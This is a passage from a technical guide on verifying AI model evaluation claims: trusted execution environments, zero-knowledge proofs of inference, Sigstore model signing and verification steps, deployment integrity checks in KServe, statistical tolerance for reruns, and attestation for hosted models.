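2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair.
3. The outsider sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the temporary public key and this number. It signs with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the random number to make sure the report isn't an old one. The outsider then compares the measurements with the expected values.
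5. If everything matches, the outsider uses the temporary key to send in encrypted data, such as the questions for test T.

The measurements cover the software loaded at the start. If the weights are loaded later, that software has to hash them and put the digest in another signed report. Readers can identify the program a measurement represents by building it from public source code and getting the same hash, or by relying on someone who has done so.

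The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is usually closed. Schnabl and colleagues also cite published attacks on TEEs, including some that extract secrets through side effects of the computation. An enclave can attest that it ran test T once, but it cannot detect whether the developer already ran the same test in 26 others, so the logged plan is as useful here as it is without special hardware.

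### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed a complete evaluation around TEEs. Before it starts, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.

In an optional first stage, the developer loads the full model into an enclave, which quantizes it and attests that the smaller copy came from the original. For the audit, the developer and the auditor each check a fresh enclave's report, then send in the encrypted model and encrypted test. The enclave runs the test code in a sandbox so malicious code in the test or the model can't tamper with the result. It outputs one overall score and an attestation linking the score to digests of the model and test, which go into a public log. In a third stage, users can send prompts to an enclave that has checked the model against the audit.

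The attestation is supposed to bind the score, but in the paper's pseudocode the audit's signing step covers only the digests of the model and the test. Anyone who builds the system should add the score to the signed data. Otherwise someone could publish a different score beside a valid attestation.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors. Besides MMLU, it ran XSum, which tests summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat, which tests responses to toxic or manipulative messages. Each test used 500 prompts.

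| | Enclave | Similar processors, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

According to the paper's table, inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, which is the table's figure for ordinary processors without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU, since the enclave itself slightly more than doubles the cost.

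People who rely on the result have to trust Amazon, which supplies both the hardware and the cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' TEEs, so readers can choose which to trust. This makes the result more credible but puts the weights and questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any of the TEEs could expose them.

The optional first stage is meant to let a developer audit the quantized copy as an approximation of the full model they deploy. The attestation proves where the copy came from, but the two versions performed differently, scoring 51.4% and 58.9% on MMLU in the prototype's tests. The signed record should state which version the auditor tested.

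### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

NVIDIA's newer GPUs support TEEs, which removes most of the prototype's speed penalty. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with and without protection. Language models lost about 1 to 3% of their speed when well configured, but could lose 30 to 40% in standard configurations. These figures exclude startup and attestation. The tests used NVIDIA's B200, a single one of which has 183 GB of usable memory, enough to hold the example's 140 GB of weights.

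In August 2026, Google and several partners announced the first test of a proprietary model in which neither side saw the other's secrets. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud, with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

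Each side also had code it wanted to hide. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting a party black out parts of its code, while a checking program confirms that the hidden parts call only approved operations, none of which can send data out. Both parties then approve the code before the enclave runs it.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini depended on proprietary components that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation report. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google states without qualification that it "cannot see the evaluator's test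 prompts". Because of these gaps, accepting that statement still requires some trust in Google.

The pilot protected the questions but gave the public no result to check. According to MINT Research, AVERI sent Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score for the model. The same setup could support a public evaluation if the enclave signed the score, the weights' digest and the commitment to the questions, and the parties agreed to publish all three.

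### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs also keep private inputs secret, but they don't require trust in a chip maker. South and colleagues applied them to evaluations in 2024 using zkSNARKs, which are short and easy to check. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and a proof for each answer. A further proof can combine the answers into a score without revealing the individual answers.

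The largest language model in their main results was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Generating one proof took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB key. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates, so even a 500-question test with one-token answers would have taken about 16 days if the proofs ran one after another. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

Proofs have become far faster since then. The best documented system, Sable (Solberg, 2026), ran on one workstation GPU. For comparison, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured a recent prover on ordinary processors, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024.

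| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 s |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 s |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters | Main operations, 512 tokens | 131 s |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | All 64 layers, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |

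The hardware and the proofs differ too much for a ranking. At Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per proof, proofs for 500 questions of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $32 and take 13 hours to generate on one GPU. They would occupy 66 GiB, and a single processor core could check them all in about two and a half hours.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so he intends the current version for open models. But anyone with a suitable GPU could rerun an open model instead, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation.

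Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. One H100 processes about 111 tokens per second in batches, but by default each proof checks only the last token of a 1,024-token passage. To prove a long answer in full, the developer would need many proofs or a looser check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what a normal server needs to process the same prompt.

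Both systems also prove results for a slightly different model from the one the developer released. The proofs use a copy of the model that computes entirely in whole numbers, which avoids the rounding differences that make training runs hard to repeat. In Solberg's tests, the copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The effect on scores was smaller, with two Qwen3 copies scoring within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. A developer who proves a score of 81% for such a copy should state that the score is the copy's and give the digests of both the copy and the original. With open weights, anyone can repeat the conversion to check that the copy came from the original.

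The proof must also cover the scoring. Checking a multiple-choice letter against an answer key is easy to include, but if a second model judges the answers, the proof must cover its computation as well. South and colleagues note that programming tests are harder still, because the proof would have to include running the code that the tested model wrote.

### Tang's proposal for public replay

These methods leave outsiders relying on special hardware or expensive proofs for as long as the weights stay secret. Audrey Tang, who worked on setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, argues that secrecy should have an end date. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposes three steps:

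1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's ID and runs the model with settings that always give the same output for the same input.
2. A TEE records the tests behind the system card, with complete transcripts and digests of the inputs.
3. The developer deposits the deployed version in escrow and commits in advance to when it will become public, for example once open models surpass it on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and replay the tests.

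Until the release, Tang would use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

Tang compares this with proprietary operating systems, which Tang says normally have reproducible builds and a hash for every component. That description is too generous, since outsiders can't rebuild Windows or macOS from source, but the proposal doesn't depend on the comparison. The proposal's main attraction is that a developer who reports a false score knows the public will eventually be able to find out, which is a deterrent even if few people ever replay a test.

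An escrow arrangement is weaker if the release date is vague. People can argue for years about whether open models have surpassed a closed one on "all tracked risks", and the developer has a reason to keep arguing. A fixed deadline for release would help, as would an escrow holder who can publish without the developer's permission. The holder should also hash the deposit on arrival, because a mismatch discovered five years later would be too late for most users.

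To replay a test, outsiders would need the container, the settings and the questions as well as the weights, and possibly the same type of GPU to get identical answers. If the evaluator kept the questions secret for longer than the weights, the public could confirm which model the evaluator tested but couldn't replay the test. The escrow deposit should therefore include the whole evaluation package, with the salt for any secret test set.

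## Checking a release from outside

Suppose a reader has downloaded the example release and wants to know whether the 81% on the model card came from testing these files. The folder contains the model's 34 files, the card and the signature file, `model.sig`. The reader also needs two signed statements, one from the developer linking the card to the weights and one from the evaluator linking the score to the weights.

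### The checks in order

1. Find out who should have signed. The developer's identity should come from somewhere other than the download site, such as the developer's own documentation. Here it is `release@example.com`, confirmed by Google's login service. The evaluator's identity should come from the evaluator.
2. Update the checking software, because old versions may accept forged signatures.
3. Check the signature and the log's inclusion proof. Sigstore's library does both with one command, in which `$PROVIDER` stands for the address of Google's login service:

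   ```
   model_signing verify example-70b \
       --signature example-70b/model.sig \
       --identity release@example.com \
       --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
   ```

4. Hash the files. The same command does this and compares the results with the signed manifest, which takes a few minutes on a fast disk.
5. Look for files that the manifest doesn't list. The command fails if it finds any, except in places it has instructions to ignore. Here those are the card and Git's own files, so the reader should make sure that the program loading the model takes nothing from them.
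6. Compute the root digest by the rule in the card and compare it with the card's 7d41...b8c6. Then check the developer's signed statement, hash the card, and compare the result with the card digest in the statement, c07e...19d2.
7. Check the evaluator's signature. The subject of the evaluation statement must also be 7d41...b8c6, and its test, settings and score must match the card.
8. Look for newer or withdrawn versions of the model, the card and the evaluation, both on the developer's site and in the public log.

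The root digest can appear not to match even when the release is untouched. The `digest` command in securesign's *Model Transparency*, a copy of Sigstore's library with newer features, would print a96e...20f4 for the example, because it leaves out file names.

IBM publishes its signing identity on a different site from its models, but its instructions give the address as `granite.preview@ibm.com` in the text and `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` in the command. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* tells users to supply the exact identity used for signing, so a genuine model may fail verification if a reader copies the wrong spelling.

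### Why the software must be current

On November 22, 2026, the security company Chainguard reported a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge Sigstore signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's developers fixed it the same day in their Go, Rust and Python libraries. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that the flaw involved Ed25519, a common type of signature. Such a signature consists of a point $R$ on a curve and a number $s$, and software accepts it if

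$$sB = R + kA$$

where $B$ is a fixed point, $A$ is the signer's public key, and $k$ is a hash that depends on the message.

Sigstore accepted the curve's identity point, which behaves like zero, as a public key. If the public key $A$ is zero, $kA$ is zero for every message, so the signature with $R$ and $s$ both zero always passes. An attacker could use the stolen token to get a certificate for this key, then get a timestamp for the signature before the certificate expired. The same signature, certificate and timestamp would then work for any file the attacker wanted to sign later.

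Installing the latest model-signing package, version 1.1.1, may leave an older copy of Sigstore's Python library with the flaw on the machine, because the package accepts any copy from version 4.0 onward. The reader has to update that library too.

### When a check fails

Most failures have an innocent explanation as well as a hostile one.

| Failure | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation |
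|---|---|---|
| No signature file | The developer doesn't sign, or someone lost the file when copying | Someone deleted it to hide altered files |
| Valid signature, unexpected signer | The developer changed its release account | An impostor signed a different model |
| Signature doesn't verify | The software is too old for the format | Someone edited the manifest |
| No log proof | The developer signed with a long-lived key | The signer wanted to avoid the public log |
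| One file doesn't match | The download broke off | Someone altered the file |
| All 30 weight files differ | Git downloaded only the pointers, or someone repacked the weights | Someone substituted another model |
| Unlisted file | A program left a temporary file | Someone added an adapter or code |
| Valid signature, but the root differs from the card's | The reader used a different hashing rule | The developer or a thief signed other weights |
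| Evaluation statement names another digest | The evaluator tested an earlier checkpoint | The developer borrowed a better model's score |
| The developer's site lists a newer version | The download site is slow to update | Someone is keeping users on a version with a known flaw |

A second download, preferably from another site, rules out a damaged transfer. IBM's instructions start by making Git fetch the real weight files instead of pointers to them, which prevents the mismatch that pointers cause. In other cases, the reader needs to ask the developer, through a contact the reader already had. Until the developer answers, the reader should treat the release as unverified, even if an innocent explanation seems plausible, because an attacker can cause a failure that looks like a common accident.

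### Whose signature counts

Anybody with an email address can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a check that accepts every valid signer establishes almost nothing. temporal-operator's *Verifying Releases*, the instructions for a small open-source tool, first gives a command that accepts only signatures from the project's own release job. It then offers a quick check described as one that "accepts any signing identity from this repo's workflows", but the identity pattern in that command is `.*`, which matches everything. The only remaining restriction is that GitHub must have issued the login token, so a signature from an automated job in any GitHub repository would pass, including a repository created by an attacker.

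This mistake is harder to make with Sigstore's library for models. The library has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, because no choice of trusted signer would suit everybody.

Even an exact identity can pass to someone else. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, whose owners had authorized particular GitHub repositories to publish them. When a repository's name was abandoned, anyone who claimed it could publish the package. GitHub says it has shipped fixes. A reader who trusts a model signed by an automated job should therefore check from time to time that the repository still belongs to the developer.

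Maintaining such a list is tedious. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) describes the same problem with container images. To check where an image came from, users must know who builds it, which identity signs its provenance record, which build service the record should name and which repository the code comes from. They need this for every project they use, and few people bother. The remedy is a single signed summary for images in the Kubernetes registry, so users need to know only one signer. A model hub could do something similar, and Sigstore expects some users to rely on the hub's check instead of running their own. Those users would have to trust the hub to check properly, and an intruder at the hub could deceive all of them at once.

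The Coalition for Secure AI prefers to let each user decide which signers to trust, partly because users can then react quickly to an attack. If an attacker takes over `release@example.com`, a company can remove that identity from its policy immediately.

### Expected digests and missing signatures

A digest from the same server as the file is as easy to replace as the file itself. Saving the digest doesn't solve this. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a saved hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since someone saved it. If an intruder swaps the weights on Monday and a company records the digest of the replacements on Tuesday, the company's software will reject the genuine weights from then on.

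Software that only warns about a missing signature has a similar weakness, because anyone who controls the storage can delete `model.sig`. Software should stop when it can't find a signature that the policy requires.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Old signatures stay valid, so if the developer replaces the example release because its chat template has a security flaw, someone who controls a download site can keep serving the old files. Security engineers call this a rollback attack.

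A reader who compares the root digest with a current card will notice if the files are old, because the card identifies one exact version. But an attacker can serve the old card along with the old files. The reader then needs current information from another source, which the last check in the procedure is meant to provide. The signed name doesn't distinguish the versions if both are called `example-70b`, so developers should include a version number in it.

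The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, uses version numbers and expiry dates to guard against an attacker presenting an old release as the current one. Software records the highest version it has received and rejects anything lower, along with any list of current releases that has expired. A model developer could sign such a list every week and have it expire after two weeks. An attacker who blocked the newer lists could then hide a new release for at most two weeks.

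Old versions also have legitimate uses. Someone checking last year's 81% needs last year's weights, even if the developer has since replaced them.

### A design for KServe

Kliukovkin has proposed building such checks into KServe, the model-serving software from the hashing tests. KServe's storage initializer, which downloads a model's files before the model server starts, would also verify them.

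The proposal assumes that the storage site and the network are hostile, but that the service's configuration, the Kubernetes system, the machine, and every other program that shares the model's storage can be trusted. An attacker who can edit the configuration could turn the check off.

Operators can pin a digest, require a signature from a particular identity, or do both. A pinned digest accepts one exact set of files, while a signature policy accepts whatever the chosen identity has signed:

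| Situation | Pinned digest | Signature policy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file in storage | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone serves an older signed release | Blocks | Accepts, unless the policy checks the version |
| Someone serves the developer's other model | Blocks | Accepts, unless the policy checks the name |
| A thief signs with the developer's account | Blocks | Accepts |
| The operator recorded the digest of a malicious copy | Accepts | Blocks |
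| The developer publishes a new release | Blocks until the operator updates the digest | Accepts |

Kliukovkin calls signatures the stronger mechanism for establishing provenance. They are stronger for showing who made the files, but a pinned digest is stricter about which files may run, so it makes sense to use both for a service whose published score belongs to one exact model. The signature policy would also check the model's name and, where available, its version. The proposal leaves open how to make sure a release is still current.

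In "enforce" mode, any error prevents the model from starting, including a missing signature, a crashed checking program or a failure to reach the service that supplies the trusted keys. Someone who controls the storage can therefore keep the model offline by deleting one file. Kliukovkin accepts this risk, and for most services an outage is probably better than running an unknown model.

"Warn" mode starts the model anyway and reports the problem. Kliukovkin intends it as a temporary step for companies with many unsigned models and says it doesn't guarantee integrity. The mode could differ between teams, but only administrators of the whole cluster could change it, so a team couldn't quietly weaken its own checks.

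The proposal also leaves open how to treat encrypted models, which KServe can already decrypt inside a trusted execution environment. If the signature covers the encrypted files, verifying it doesn't directly confirm the digests on the model card, which were computed from the decrypted files.

### Why a check before the download is not enough

Kubernetes can inspect a request to start a program and reject it. Companies already use these admission checks for container images, because a request can name an image by its digest, and the software that fetches the image rejects it if the digest doesn't match.

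For a model in ordinary cloud storage, the request contains only an address. KServe downloads the files after Kubernetes approves the request, so the admission check can't inspect the downloaded files. It could inspect the files at the address before approving the request, but the owner of the storage could swap them before the download. The check could also add an expected digest to the request, but the program that downloads the files would still have to check them against that digest.

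Admission checks can verify a model packaged as a container image only if Kubernetes' own software fetches the image. Kliukovkin has also written an option for older clusters in which the storage initializer downloads the image itself. Admission checks can't verify files downloaded this way, and the integrity proposal leaves that option for later.

### Between the check and the use

A file can also change after the check. KServe's storage initializer would verify the model once and leave it in a disk area that several programs may share. A malicious program among them could alter the weights before the model server reads them. Kliukovkin's design gives the model server read-only access but doesn't restrict the other programs.

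Restarts extend the gap between checking files and loading them. If only the model server crashes and restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the storage initializer again, so the server may load files that were last checked weeks earlier. Reusing the result of an earlier check is safe only if the software stores it under the digest of the files' contents. If the software stores the result under the files' address, it will treat new files at that address as already checked.

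OpenSSF recommends checking signatures each time someone uses a model, including when they upload it to a hub, deploy it or use it to build another model. Hashing the weights again as the server loads them would narrow the gap further.

### Sigstore's operator and the status of the proposal

The closest existing tool is Sigstore's model-validation operator, the Kubernetes add-on that checks signatures before a program starts. The user specifies where the model and signature are, who should have signed, and which login service should have confirmed the signer's identity. The operator then adds a checking step to each program that has the right label, and the program doesn't start if the check fails. This step reads the actual files, so it avoids the main weakness of admission checks.

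Sigstore's operator works only with files on a disk attached to the program, and it has no option for pinning a digest. The label must be present when Kubernetes creates the program's pod (its group of containers), since adding it later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. If the person deploying the program forgets the label, nothing checks the model. KServe's proposed check would be part of the download, and an administrator could require it for every model the storage initializer fetches from ordinary storage. But Sigstore's operator works with programs other than KServe and has a prototype mode that keeps checking the files while the model is running.

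Sigstore introduced the operator as an early alpha that allowed only one set of rules per namespace, a division of the cluster that companies often assign to a team. Two models with different signers therefore needed separate namespaces.

KServe's developers were still reviewing the integrity proposal in July 2026 and had not announced its adoption by early December. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, April 2026) does not list model verification among the headline features.

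### Repeating the test

Matching digests don't show that the evaluator measured 81% on these weights, so a reader with the evaluation package and enough hardware may want to rerun the test.

The new score will probably differ a little. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (how many questions the software processes together). They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so there was no deliberate randomness. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format.

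| Model | Test | BF16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0 |

As in training, the differences come from rounding, which slightly changes the probability of each token. In one case, one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two answers differed from that word on. The DeepSeek model writes out long chains of reasoning, so its answers have more chances to diverge.

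AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. If the DeepSeek model were as unstable on each AIME question as on each MATH500 question, the smaller test alone would raise the standard deviation from 1.04 to about 4.2 points. The rest of the 9.15 points probably reflects harder problems and longer answers.

Computing in 32-bit precision removes most of the variation but is slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a faster method that gave bit-identical results for linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) on three generations of GPU. The fix in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) adds under 4% to response time for small batches. It makes answers at different precisions agree more often but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Most readers will therefore have to allow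 some tolerance when comparing their results with the published ones.

### How much tolerance to allow

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the 81% came from one run on 1,000 questions, and the reader also does one run. If both use the same questions, only run-to-run variation matters. Suppose the example model varies as much per question as the DeepSeek model did on MATH500, which has 500 questions. The standard deviation of one run is then

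$$1.04 \times \sqrt{\frac{500}{1000}} \approx 0.74 \text{ points}$$

and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is

$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.74 \approx 1.04 \text{ points}$$

About 95% of honest reruns should score within 2 points of the original (1.96 times this figure). A score between 79% and 83% is therefore consistent with the card. A score of 77% would need an explanation, though the first to suspect is a difference in settings.

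The reader may prefer 1,000 new questions of the same kind, perhaps because the developer might have trained on the old ones. One set of questions may then happen to be easier than the other. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{1000}} \approx 1.24 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% range for the difference is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.24 \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

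Any score from about 77.6% to 84.4% is consistent with the card. This range already includes the rounding variation, because the formula covers every random reason for a right or wrong answer. Narrowing the range to one point either side would take about 12,000 questions in each test, so a developer who exaggerates by a point or two will usually go undetected.

With the same questions, the reader can learn more by comparing individual answers, if the evaluator has published the raw outputs. In the first example, a standard deviation of 1.04 points, or 10.4 questions, implies that about $10.4^2 \approx 108$ of the 1,000 questions change between right and wrong from one run to the next, roughly half in each direction. An unrelated model that also scored 81% would disagree on about

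$$2 \times 0.81 \times 0.19 \times 1000 \approx 308 \text{ questions}$$

if its mistakes were independent of the first model's. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the true number would be lower, and a close relative such as an earlier checkpoint might be impossible to distinguish this way. But if 250 answers change while the total stays at 81%, the reader has good reason to ask which model the evaluator tested.

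## Checking a model that is available only through a hosted service

All the checks so far require the reader to have the model's files. Suppose the developer instead keeps the 140 GB of files on its own servers and sells access through an API. The model card still reports 81% on test T, but the reader receives only the model's answers.

### Publishing the digest of secret weights

The developer can still put the root digest, 7d41...b8c6, in the model card and log a signed statement linking the digest to the card. Unlike a secret test set, the weights need no salt, because nobody can guess 140 GB of numbers. The exception is a developer that secretly serves somebody else's open model, since anyone could hash that model's files by the same rule and find the match.

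The digest commits the developer to one set of weights. If a regulator or court later gets access, it can hash the weights it receives and detect whether the developer has substituted a better-behaved checkpoint. This works only if the developer keeps the original weights, since nobody can check the digest of deleted files. The statement must also name one release, because a developer that logs the digests of fifty checkpoints can later pick whichever suits it. If the service switches to a quantized copy at busy times, the developer should list that copy's digest too.

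An auditor also has to hash the right copy. A match with the company's archive shows that the company kept the weights, but its servers may have been running different ones. To check the servers, the auditor would have to select some that are in use, without warning the company, then hash the weights in their memory and compare the result with a published tensor digest. The result would apply only to the day of the inspection.

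### How a client can refuse the wrong model

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can give users evidence about the server that is answering them now. As in an attested evaluation, the server hashes the weights as it loads them and produces a hardware-signed report on its software, the weights and a public key. For a hosted service, the developer also lists the measurements of the approved software and the digest of the approved weights in a public log. The user's client program checks the log for the reported values and sends the question, encrypted with the server's public key, only if it finds them all.

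Only the attested server can read the question, so the developer can't divert it to a cheaper model. The developer must log a new digest before changing the weights, or clients will stop connecting. The new digest shows outsiders that the model changed, but not how.

The approved software could still forward questions to another server or load different weights after the report, so somebody has to inspect the software behind each measurement. Somebody also has to inspect the client, because a client that doesn't compare the report with the log will connect even to servers running unapproved software.

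### What Apple's public log covers

The main service of this kind in everyday use is Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for the models on iPhones and other Apple devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the 2024 design, in which the company records measurements of all its server code in an append-only log. A device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so researchers may have to wait three months to inspect software that is already answering requests.

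These commitments cover software. Apple states that model files on the servers have the same integrity protection as code, which should prevent an intruder from altering them, but it doesn't promise to log their digests. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the released software on a Mac with "demonstration models". The log might identify the production weights indirectly, for example if a logged measurement covered a package containing them. But Apple's public commitments don't establish this, so users can't rely on the log to show which weights produced a response.

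Outsiders can inspect Apple's compiled programs but can't rebuild them from source and get the same digests, because Apple publishes only part of the source and its builds aren't reproducible. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports the same problem with Meta's private cloud.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found a case where the published source code would have misled readers about the live service. The code checks the signature on one of the access tokens that a device sends with its request, but the service still answered when they overwrote that signature with zeros. They reported this and other findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but left the checks unchanged. The flaw concerns access to the service and isn't evidence that Apple changed the model.

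They also tested Apple's published benchmark results. Apple offers no API for such tests, so they turned off security protections on a Mac and sent more than 40,000 requests of their own. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the model scored somewhat below Apple's figure. The gap could equally be due to a different model or to differences in prompts or settings. They also reported that the model stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, even though a new model had been announced in January. If the log listed the weights, anyone could have checked this by looking for a new digest.

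Apple has since begun extending the system to Google's data centers, which use NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a public ledger will list all the hardware, and attestation of the most sensitive components will depend on at least two independent vendors. As before, Apple promises to publish the software but doesn't mention logging the weights.

Companies also use ordinary audits. For the first release of its Private AI Compute service, Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and planned to add more attestation later. Apple (2026) published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. An auditor can examine staff procedures, which hardware measurements don't capture, but users have to trust the auditor's findings.

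### Attesting each answer

Attesting the server at startup doesn't give users a record they can show to others. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) signs such a record for each answer. It was designed for people who want to run a model over each other's private data, but the same records could support a claim about which weights a service used.

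The system hashes the weights once, at startup, and signs the digest. For each request, it signs a hash covering the system prompt, the input, the model's digest and the output. A verifier who knows the expected digest can confirm which weights produced the output. The digest covers both the base model and an adapter that Duddu and He trained to resist leaking private data, so it wouldn't match the digest of the base model alone.

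The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel server. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds in the first set of tests. If the weights were in 16-bit form, that is about 0.25 to 0.28 GB/s, and the example release would take eight or nine minutes at that rate. Kliukovkin's server hashed about four times as fast on one core, so the hashing could probably be made faster.

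Measurement and hardware attestation added 0.02 to 0.18% to the running time after startup. The server can reduce this overhead in two ways. It can combine the records of several users in a Merkle tree and have the hardware sign only the root. It can also create a signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest that key once, and use it for all later records. The second method reduced the overhead to 0.014% or less.

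These percentages look small partly because the system is slow, as a second model takes 8.6 seconds to check each answer for leaks. In one set of tests, attestation took about 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant, which would still be only around 1% of the time for a service that answers in one second. The figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, which Duddu and He estimate at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

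### A public manifest for a secret model

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rubric secret because applicants could otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the approved model and didn't alter the proposal.

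Before the evaluations begin, the agency signs a manifest containing the digests of the model, rubric, prompt template and software, and puts it in a public log. The TEE's report must match this manifest. For each proposal, the TEE signs a bundle containing digests of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the full model input, along with the output and a timestamp. An appeals board can check the bundle without seeing the weights. Apple's published commitments lack this explicit link between a public log and a digest of the model.

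The software that removes hidden text from proposals runs outside the TEE, so the board has to repeat that step to make sure nobody removed anything else. The digests of the rubric and prompt need a salt, because applicants might guess the wording.

Bicakci's paper describes a design without a prototype. It gives no overhead figures and recommends measuring overhead in the actual deployment. It says the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained its own manifest, and that an independent custodian would be preferable. Even with an independent custodian, a valid bundle shows only that the approved system produced the score, not that the score was fair.

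### A draft standard for signed answers

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data, through the weights and any quantized copy, to the deployed service and each answer. This is the Internet Engineering Task Force draft that records a digest of the conversion program. It is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the task force hasn't adopted it as a standard. Its stated expiry date was October 2, 2026.

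Under the draft, each answer comes with a signature that covers digests of the question, the answer and the weights, as well as the time and a number that prevents reuse. The provider publishes the verification key on its website. A user who keeps the question and the signed answer can later prove what the provider sent.

However, the provider fills in the weights' digest itself. If it secretly switches to a cheaper model, it can keep signing answers with the old digest, and every signature will still verify. The deployment record has a field for a hardware report, which could expose the switch if the report covered the loaded weights. But the draft's verification steps don't include checking that report, even for a full regulatory audit.

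The signatures could still help an auditor who gets the committed weights. The auditor can compute how likely those weights were to produce each word of a saved answer. A long answer full of very unlikely words would be strong evidence that another model wrote it, and the provider couldn't deny having sent the answer. Users should also save the verification key, since the draft lets providers remove old keys from their websites after a grace period.

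### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, has proposed a standard for developers who let customers run a secret model on the customers' own hardware. Its Weight Custody Manifest identifies the weights and lists the server software that may decrypt them. The manifest is signed by the developer and by a custodian, who runs the service that releases the decryption key. To get the key, a server must send that service fresh hardware evidence. The service checks the evidence against the manifest and encrypts the key so that only that server can read it. The server must also renew its permission regularly or stop serving the model.

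The standard mainly protects the developer from the customer. It could also help people check a disclosure, because the manifest can tie the encrypted weights to a published release by linking to an OpenSSF model signature. But the key service approves a server before any questions arrive. The operator could keep the right weights on that server and send users' questions to another machine, so users would still need attestation of the server that answers them.

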